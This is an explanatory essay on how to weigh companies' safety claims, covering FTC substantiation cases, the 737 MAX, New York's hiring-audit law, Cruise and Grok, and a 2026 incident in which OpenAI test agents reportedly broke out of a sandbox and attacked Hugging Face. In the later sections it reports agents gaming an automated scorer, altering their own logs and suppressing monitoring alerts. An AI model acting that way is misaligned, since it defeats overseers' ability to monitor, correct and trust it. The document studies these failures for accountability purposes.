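Congress had passed no general equivalent by October 2026, and the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

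### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law against deceptive business practices, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This rule covers what AI companies say about their products. The FTC set it out in a 1972 case against Pfizer over a sunburn treatment and explained it in a 1984 policy statement. A company can break the rule even if its claim later turns out to be true, because it had no grounds to believe the claim when it made it.

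How much evidence is enough depends on the type of product and claim, the benefits if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. If an advertisement claims a level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the company must have at least that much. "Our software is responsible" is probably too vague to need any evidence, but the triage company's miss rate concerns patients' safety, so the company would need good tests on patients like those its customer hospitals treat.

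The company can run those tests itself. The FTC asks whether the evidence was sound and whether the company had it when it published the claim. The FTC will consider evidence gathered afterwards only in limited circumstances, so a company can't normally publish a claim and wait for an investigation before testing it.

In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, Workado sold the tool for text of all kinds, but the detection model was trained to work only on academic writing. Independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, while guessing would score 50% if half the texts were AI-written. Workado may have had a real basis for a narrower claim. The settlement bars it from making claims about how well such tools work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when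 it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, said that its software had no gender or racial bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and altered them to make more. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, had found that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision agreed to make claims about accuracy or bias only after reliable testing, and to document that testing.

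The FTC was able to challenge IntelliVision's claim with an existing government test. Where no outside test exists, it has to rely on documents it demands from the company. Neither settlement included a fine, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, though it can seek penalties if the company breaks the resulting order. A company with poor evidence may therefore conclude that its first unsupported claim will cost it little.

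### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a longer-running test of regulators relying on a manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new aircraft are safe, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the work on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has chosen and managed those employees under FAA supervision. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

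The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit documents to the FAA explaining the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence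 that Boeing had told the FAA about this. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf were supposed to judge the aircraft neutrally, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure.

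The AI Act leaves a similar gap, because a provider must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" but initially decides for itself whether a change is substantial. A triage company that retrains its software on new patients could call this a routine update, and an authority would have no reason to check.

The 737 MAX crashes are weaker evidence against delegation itself. US airlines had an excellent safety record for years while manufacturers did much of the certification work. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all of that work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA also made a serious mistake of its own after the Lion Air crash. Its analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing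 worked on the problem.

Congress kept the system of delegation but tightened it in a law passed in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, bars manufacturers from interfering with their work, and requires applicants to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. These changes target the failure in the MAX case, where the FAA relied on Boeing for facts it had no other way to learn.

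### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried requiring outside audits instead. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, though one of them still pays for the audit.

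The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the software, although publishing that figure would invite a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer that lets a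 manager overrule the software's ranking can conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't distinguish exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

An employer with a bad ratio can therefore stop publishing audits, or never start, and look like an employer that doesn't use such software. The 18 published audits are probably a favourable sample, so they are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

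Enforcement could have separated the two groups, but the city did little of it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which rejected applicants can hardly make about software the employer never disclosed, and had received two in two years.

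## Why are assurances made after an incident discounted?

Most of the rules regulators have written concern claims a company makes before anything goes wrong. Suppose instead that the triage software ranks a patient too low in March 2026 and she dies. In April, the company announces that it has reviewed the case and its software worked properly. The family, the hospital and any regulator should give this announcement less weight than they gave the company's claims a year earlier, even if the same engineer signed both.

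In the earlier illustration, a company with bad software would announce "safe" with probability 0.80, because some such companies would stay silent out of conscience or caution. After a death, silence looks like an admission of fault. If 95% of companies with bad software and 98% of companies with good software would deny fault, the likelihood ratio for the company's assurance falls from 1.19 to 1.03. If a death is three times as likely when the software falls short of the claim, it also cuts the hospital's confidence from 70% to about 44%. The company's denial then adds less than one percentage point.

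### How honest people get it wrong

Many denials are sincere. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a real collision in Texas between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the injured rider and the other the driver. Each predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. The gap between the two sides' predictions was also less than half as large in the second group.

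When the triage company's engineer opens the logs in April, she already knows which side she is on.

Staff also have to remember what they knew and when, and questions can change memories. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered seeing some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". An incident review that asks staff "when did you first notice that the monitoring had failed?" could have a similar effect.

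In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), the English judge George Leggatt drew on research on memory. He wrote that preparing for a trial biases witnesses' memories, and that judges in commercial cases should place little if any reliance on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, working instead from documents and known or probable facts. The Court of Appeal has since warned, in *Kogan v Martin* (2019), that this is not a general rule and that judges must still weigh all the evidence, including testimony. Even so, Leggatt's concern about memory explains why an email written before an incident often counts for more than a careful account written afterward.

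### What lawyers can keep back

After a serious incident, lawyers usually take charge of the company's investigation. They decide who interviews the staff, what goes into writing and who sees the drafts. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that this can include what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. The separate work-product doctrine protects most material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

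Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. The family can still get the 2024 test records and ask the engineer under oath how many tests she ran, but they usually won't get the notes of her April interview.

Federal procedure also lets the company's lawyers consult several experts, call the one whose results help and, in most circumstances, legally withhold what the others found from the other side. This creates the same problem as reporting only the best of several tests.

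Legal privilege can also reduce what a company learns from an incident. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell technical investigators not to write a full report or recommend fixes, because an opponent might get hold of the document.

Lawyers have reason to worry that a court will order a company to disclose its incident report. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank for this kind of work. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway.

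The Supreme Court gave a good argument for privilege in *Upjohn*. Without it, employees won't speak frankly to the company's lawyers, and the company then can't get sound advice. Many courts also refuse to hold a claim of privilege against a party. California's Evidence Code, for instance, forbids jurors to infer anything from one. A hospital or an acquirer has no such restriction, so it can ask for the working papers behind a reassuring summary and trust the summary less if the company refuses.

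### Cruise's account of its crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

In its statement to the press, Cruise blamed the human driver and stressed that the taxi had braked aggressively, but left out the dragging. Cruise also left it out of the report it sent the next day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Both documents were mostly accurate about what they described.

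Cruise's cars had recorded the whole event. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff played the video at those meetings without pointing out the dragging, and the firm found that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

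Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people before publishing its findings in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders had intended to mislead anyone. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

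The law firm's favourable finding on intent is hard to reconcile with that admission, although companies sometimes accept prosecutors' wording to avoid a trial. Its unfavourable findings have held up better, and a firm that Cruise had chosen and paid had little reason to invent them.

| Authority | Outcome for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended permits, October 2023 |
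| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement, 2024 |

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its taxis in San Francisco.

A record counts as contemporaneous here if someone made it before anyone needed it for a dispute. The video meets that test, but Cruise's report to NHTSA doesn't, although the report's prompt filing might have led a reader to trust it.

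### xAI's statement about Grok

A company can describe a fix as selectively as it describes a crash. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. On 14 January, the day California opened an investigation, X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

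Over the following days, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asking for sexualised versions. They often added that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests. When the reporters tried again near the end of January, it complied with 29 of 43. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or nearly the same requests.

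The fall from 82% to 67% may reflect a real improvement or chance, since both samples are small. The reporters chose requests that they thought might expose a problem, so neither figure shows how often ordinary users got such images. But both are strong evidence that xAI had not solved the problem.

X's announcement may still have been accurate. It covered the Grok account that replies publicly on X, where Reuters found that the flood of such images had slowed, but people could also use the chatbot privately. A worried reader would have taken the announcement to mean that Grok no longer produced these images. An assurance made after an incident needs especially close reading to see which product, behaviour and users it covers, because the company's lawyers have probably thought about each of them.

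Reuters could check xAI's statement within days because anyone could use Grok. It is much harder for outsiders to check a company's statement about an incident inside its own laboratory.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

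The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on what OpenAI said before July. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in "sandboxes" (sealed-off computer environments) strong enough to hold the models. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, so their exact wording and dates will matter if the case goes to trial. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

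The attack took place while those assurances were in place. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the main dates from OpenAI's own investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the breach begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack starts |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has broken in |
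| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI went public quickly, a day after it found the evidence. But in the headline of its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", so someone who read only the headline wouldn't have learned whose agents had attacked whom.

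The company added dated updates to that announcement on 29 July and 26 August. Dubach defends this practice in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, arguing that a dated correction preserves the record of what an organisation knew and what changed, whereas a silent edit would destroy it.

The early explanation of the agents' motive turned out to be incomplete, which can happen without anyone lying. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. A month later, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

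The most credible parts of OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, are those that hurt the company. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. An interested party rarely volunteers such facts, so they deserve nearly full weight.

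OpenAI's favourable statements need more care. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), while Hugging Face said that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. Both can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is a little reassuring for ChatGPT users, but OpenAI reached the conclusion after studying the attack, so it is weaker evidence that the guardrails would catch an attack nobody has studied. It also raises the question of why OpenAI ran the tests without the guardrails.

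Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report had no code and left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI may have had security reasons for the omissions, but it didn't reply when Forlini asked about the instructions.

By then, officials had started asking for more. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September, Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information.

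In its complaint, the state describes OpenAI's reply as a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The remark about blog posts is insulting but sound, because Bonta's office could already read them. A subpoena is useful because it can bring out records that the company would not have chosen to publish, such as alerts, internal messages and test logs from May and June. When a reply consists mainly of published material, the company is still choosing what the state sees.

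The state also alleges a large gap between what OpenAI published and what it knew. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. If so, anyone relying on the public disclosures would have underestimated how often this happened.

The gap between 27 and 80 doesn't prove concealment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial or never left OpenAI's network, and OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public. The 80 is still stronger evidence than the 27, because OpenAI gave that figure to an investigator against its own interest.

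In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He cited detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

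The first part of that answer is somewhat persuasive, because OpenAI did publish its own mistakes and let outsiders read agents' transcripts. The complaint about being singled out is weaker. If other laboratories also struggle to control their agents, that may be a reason to sue them too, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

The state's allegations are unproven, and no court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK reported the suit. Bonta's lawyers make them "based on information and belief", meaning that they believe them but don't claim to know them first-hand. The lawyers also wrote the complaint to win a case, and they already knew about the attack when they called it "entirely foreseeable". Until the state produces the records, readers should discount the complaint for the same reasons as OpenAI's posts.

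The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of profits, and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. With two named defendants and 80 violations, the penalties would come to only $400,000, but California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which would make the total far larger.

### Repairs after the event

Companies usually fix things after an incident and then point to the fixes. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence limits how an opponent can use those fixes as evidence. If the triage company moves its cutoff in May, the family can't use that change to prove that the March version was defective or that the company was negligent. Without the rule, companies might put off repairs to avoid appearing to admit fault. The family can still use the change for other purposes, such as showing that a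 different cutoff was feasible if the company denies it.

Bonta filed in a state court, where California's version of the rule applies. It covers evidence offered to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict product liability, where an injured person doesn't have to prove fault.

The protection for repairs may not extend to the investigation that led to them. In 1992, the federal appeals court in Boston held that an analysis of an accident isn't itself a remedial measure. A frank report can therefore hurt the company that publishes it, which is partly why companies seldom publish one.

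A fix made after an incident is good evidence of how a company's controls work now, but it shows little about how well they worked before. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, last updated in September 2024, draws this distinction for companies under criminal investigation. It directs prosecutors to consider how well a company's programme for preventing misconduct worked both when the offence took place and when they decide whether to bring charges. Prosecutors ask whether the company designed the programme well, gave it enough staff and authority, and made it work in practice. The 2024 version adds questions about how the company manages the risks of its AI.

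A company that built an excellent programme after the offence can receive a lighter outcome, but it can't claim that it had good controls when the offence happened. Under the guidance, it also matters whether the company has tested its improvements to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. Evidence of such testing is useful in any post-incident assurance. Readers can check a statement such as "we replayed the July attack and nine others against the new controls, which stopped eight", but they learn almost nothing from "we have strengthened our safeguards".

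Although the California case is civil, it also involves both penalties for what OpenAI did and said before the suit and court orders about what it may do next. OpenAI says it now tests models in more isolated environments, with tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These safeguards bear directly on whether court orders are needed, and a judge can give OpenAI's statements about them real weight if the company lets somebody test those statements.

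Dates also matter when a company promises restraint. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, the state says that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Six days may have been enough to fix the problem, but outsiders can't judge that unless OpenAI said in advance what conditions had to be met before training resumed.

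### Records made before anyone needs them

A company that wants its assurances to carry weight after an incident has to do most of the work beforehand, starting with a fixed test plan. Before running the triage test, the engineer writes down which hospitals the cases will come from, how many cases there will be, what counts as a miss, where the cutoff lies, what result would count as failure, and how many times she will run the test.

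Some evidence from medicine suggests that it matters whether people commit to a measure of success before they see the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large trials, funded by a US government institute, of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because newer drugs also had to beat better existing care.

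The record must also identify exactly what the company tested. A product name is not enough, because companies change products without renaming them. For an AI system, the record should specify the model's weights, its standing instructions, its safety filters and the tools it can use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran with fewer safeguards than the public products, so an accurate test report on the public version would not have described them.

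To prove later that it hasn't rewritten the plan, the company can use a cryptographic digest, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file.

1. The engineer saves the plan and the version details in one file, with a long random number added so that nobody can guess the contents.
2. She runs the file through a public method such as SHA-256, which returns 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string.
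3. She publishes the string, or sends it to an outside service that stamps it with the date. The plan itself stays secret.
4. After a dispute starts, the company hands over the file. Anyone can run the same method and check that the result matches the dated string.

It is practically impossible to write a different file with the same digest, so a match shows that the file existed by the date the digest was recorded and that nobody has altered it since. US courts are used to this technique. Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of electronic data is authentic, commonly by comparing digests.

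However, a digest doesn't show that the contents are true or that this was the only plan. A company could deposit twenty plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. To guard against this, it can deposit its plans with an outsider in a numbered series, so that any missing number is noticeable. It can do the same with its results, including the bad ones.

Logs also need protection, because they are often the best record of what a system did. In a simple scheme, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an entry then has to recalculate every later one. Staff with full access could still do that, so the company should send the latest digest to an outsider every day.

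An AI agent under test may tamper with its own logs. Forlini reports that the agents in the July attack made a large effort to alter the logs of their actions so that the scorer would accept their answers. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in the complaint that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can edit their own records, those records are barely better evidence than a company's later recollection. The logs have to be stored on machines where the agents can only add new entries.

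These precautions cost little before an incident and can't be added afterwards. Someone reading a company's post-incident assurance can therefore ask what the company had put in a fixed, dated record beforehand. Having no such record is a mildly bad sign, since the tools for making one are free.

### Why an early assurance goes stale

An early record remains good evidence about the version and date it describes, but it becomes weaker evidence about the product as the software changes. If the triage company updates its software every month, and each update has a 10% chance of pushing the miss rate above 1%, the chance that none of the first six updates has done so is about 53% (0.9⁶). A hospital relying on the January report in July would have little assurance that the miss rate was still within 1%, even if the report was accurate when written.

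Changes to a model can be large and hard to notice from outside. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, objected that neither version was really working out the answer. The earlier version tended to guess "prime" and the later one "not prime", and the first draft of the study had used only prime numbers. They were right that this is a change in behaviour more than in ability, but the distinction hardly matters for an assurance, because a hospital using the software depends on how it behaves.

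An assurance that a sandbox will contain a company's models can become false even if the sandbox doesn't change, because the models may become more capable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents in the July attack exploited security flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. An engineer who declared the same test environment secure a year earlier might have been right if the models at the time were too weak to exploit those flaws, but OpenAI kept making its models more capable.

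Companies can limit the damage to their credibility by saying what would make an assurance expire. The triage company could state that its figure of 4 misses in 1,000 applies to version 3.2 at city hospitals and expires if the software is retrained. It could then repeat its fixed test plan on new cases after each update. Reusing the old cases would be cheaper, but the developers might have tuned the software to them by then.

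## What does an outside assessor add?

An outside assessor adds evidence only if she could have reached and disclosed a result the company disliked. The triage company could hire a laboratory to rerun the engineer's test plan after every update. If the company chose the laboratory, supplied the cases and could stop it from publishing, the laboratory's report would carry little more weight than the engineer's own.

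The word "independent" on the cover of a report doesn't settle whether she could. A reader needs answers to eight questions.

- Who selects the assessor? A company that can choose among ten laboratories can choose the most lenient.
- Who pays, and in what form? Free computing and free access are worth something too.
- Who sets the scope? A laboratory that tests only city hospitals' records can't find a problem at rural ones.
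- What can the assessor see? She may get the raw records, or a summary that the company wrote.
- Whom can she interview, and does anyone from the company sit in?
- Who edits the report? A company can leave every fact alone and still soften the wording.
- Who decides whether the report comes out, and with what removed?
- Who decides whether she gets the next engagement?

The right to publish matters most when the result is bad. In the earlier illustration, a competent assessor passed 90% of sound triage software and 20% of software that fell short, so a pass raised the hospital's confidence from 70% to 91%. A fail from the same assessor should lower its confidence from 70% to 23%. But if the company can suppress the report, the hospital never sees the fail and stays at 70%, unless it knows the assessment took place.

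The company could also hire five assessors and publish one pass. If the assessors make their mistakes independently, a company with bad software has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. A published pass should then raise the hospital's confidence only to 78%.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders study what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organisations are nonprofits that study AI risk. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

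The researchers took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They needed it to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with over 70,000 messages and files. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that the study was therefore not exactly complete. That criticism is fair, though the researchers had pointed out the problem themselves.

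OpenAI planned for the assessors to spend two days on site at the end of July. They asked how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The people who chose the data had to answer to someone who could say publicly that the data weren't enough, which is one of the clearest benefits of using an outsider.

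OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, how OpenAI investigated the attack, or its planned fixes. The researchers also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their work. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in that period, but not of what OpenAI says about its new safeguards, even though both reports appeared on the same day.

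OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also stated at the top that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A statement like this lets the reader rely on the researchers' judgement of what is missing, instead of OpenAI's.

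The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. These considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. Few assessors admit this so plainly, and it is a reason to give the report's facts and counts more weight than how it characterizes them.

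OpenAI had influenced a METR text before. In a review of how OpenAI tested one of its open-weight models, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and that its conclusions hadn't changed.

METR can avoid most of these problems by working without the company's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having "no company involvement". DeepSeek didn't choose the assessor, set the scope or review the text, but METR could test only what DeepSeek had released publicly. An assessor who wants to see more usually has to accept some of the company's terms.

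### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders have mostly tested the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while staff are using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending questions to a model. Apollo, a research organisation that tests models for deception, does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the July attack supports its argument. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so examining the released product would not have revealed the attack.

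In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Reuters, the one-page Accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out, which leaves the companies to decide.

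Control over publication quickly became disputed. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

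Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted between 5 and 8 October.

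A company can legitimately want to protect its trade secrets, but it doesn't need a right of approval to do so. It can redact particular facts, and the assessor can mark where they were. A right of approval lets the company withhold the whole report, and the assessor may not be free to explain why. Anthropic's distinction also gives it the most control over the evaluators it knows least, who may be the most eager to be invited back.

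Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced the choice in September, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. But Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude models, so an unfavourable report from Faculty could hurt a product that its parent company sells. That doesn't mean Faculty will go easy on Anthropic, but it is a reason to want the full terms published before relying on a favourable result.

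### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and will test the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

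- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

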